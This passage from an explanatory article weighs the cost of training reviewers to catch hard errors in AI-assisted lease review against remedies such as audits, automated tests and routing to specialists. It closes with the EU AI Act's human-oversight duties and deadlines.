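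The expert time required may be the biggest obstacle for a small firm. If leases took as long to verify as the medical answers, two experts would need 97 hours between them for 100 cases, or 139 hours if they had to discard 30% as unreliable. In the original worked example, a paralegal who checked all 1,000 commercial leases caught 60% of the errors. If training raised that to 75%, she would miss 75 errors instead of 120, and the firm would save 37.5 hours of repairs. It would recover the 139 hours after about 3,700 leases, not counting her practice time. The 15-point gain is a guess, since nobody has measured what this training achieves. A high-volume reviewer or a hospital could justify the time more easily, because it has more cases or more serious errors.

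### Other ways to catch hard errors

Training is only one way to deal with errors that reviewers miss, and the alternatives fail for different reasons.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it needs | Main weakness on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Knowledge of the error rate | Time to check outputs that look fine | Auditors may miss the errors too |
| Automated tests | Share of errors caught | A way to specify the right result | Tests cover fewer of the possible errors |
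| Tools for easier checking | Share of errors caught | Evidence that exposes mistakes and omissions | The display may repeat the AI's mistakes |
| Routing to specialists | Share of errors caught | A visible sign of which cases are hard | Specialists are scarce and expensive |
| Graded training | Choice of what to check, and share of errors caught | Verified errors at each level | Answers may be missing, and models change |

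Random audits are the best place to start because they reveal missed errors and supply the material a training course needs. A lawyer should do at least some of the audits, since a paralegal who can't recognise level 3 errors will report that there are none.

Once the firm knows the error rate, it can easily tell its reviewers, but this may affect some reviewers more than others. Partway through the *FindTheFlaws* medical work, the researchers told the clinicians that the AI got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician then agreed with the AI less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answers more often (58%, up from 46%). The pooled rates for nine other clinicians barely changed.

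The firm has to route new forms by something visible, such as the number of amendments in the file, because nobody can know an error's level on the scorecard before finding the error. This works only if the visible feature predicts the hard errors, and the audits can test whether it does.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends another safeguard, in which the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's. This should reduce automation bias, but the reviewer has to do much of the work herself, so the firm loses most of the time the AI would have saved. It would make sense for a few cases where a mistake is very expensive.

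A document-by-document list of what the assistant used would probably help reviewers catch overlooked amendments more than weeks of practice would, and it might still work after a change of model. Training is a better choice where the warning signs are hard to describe or to build into software.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which include hiring and credit scoring but probably not reading leases for a property firm. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires the system's design to let those people understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias. The Act does not prescribe a test of whether overseers can find errors in easy or hard cases.

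*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of people overseeing an AI that assesses job applicants. They decide when to intervene based on their training, duties and discretion, so inadequate training could leave a gap in the oversight.

The Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Organisations should confirm which date applies to them. Since February 2, 2025, a broader duty has required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough.
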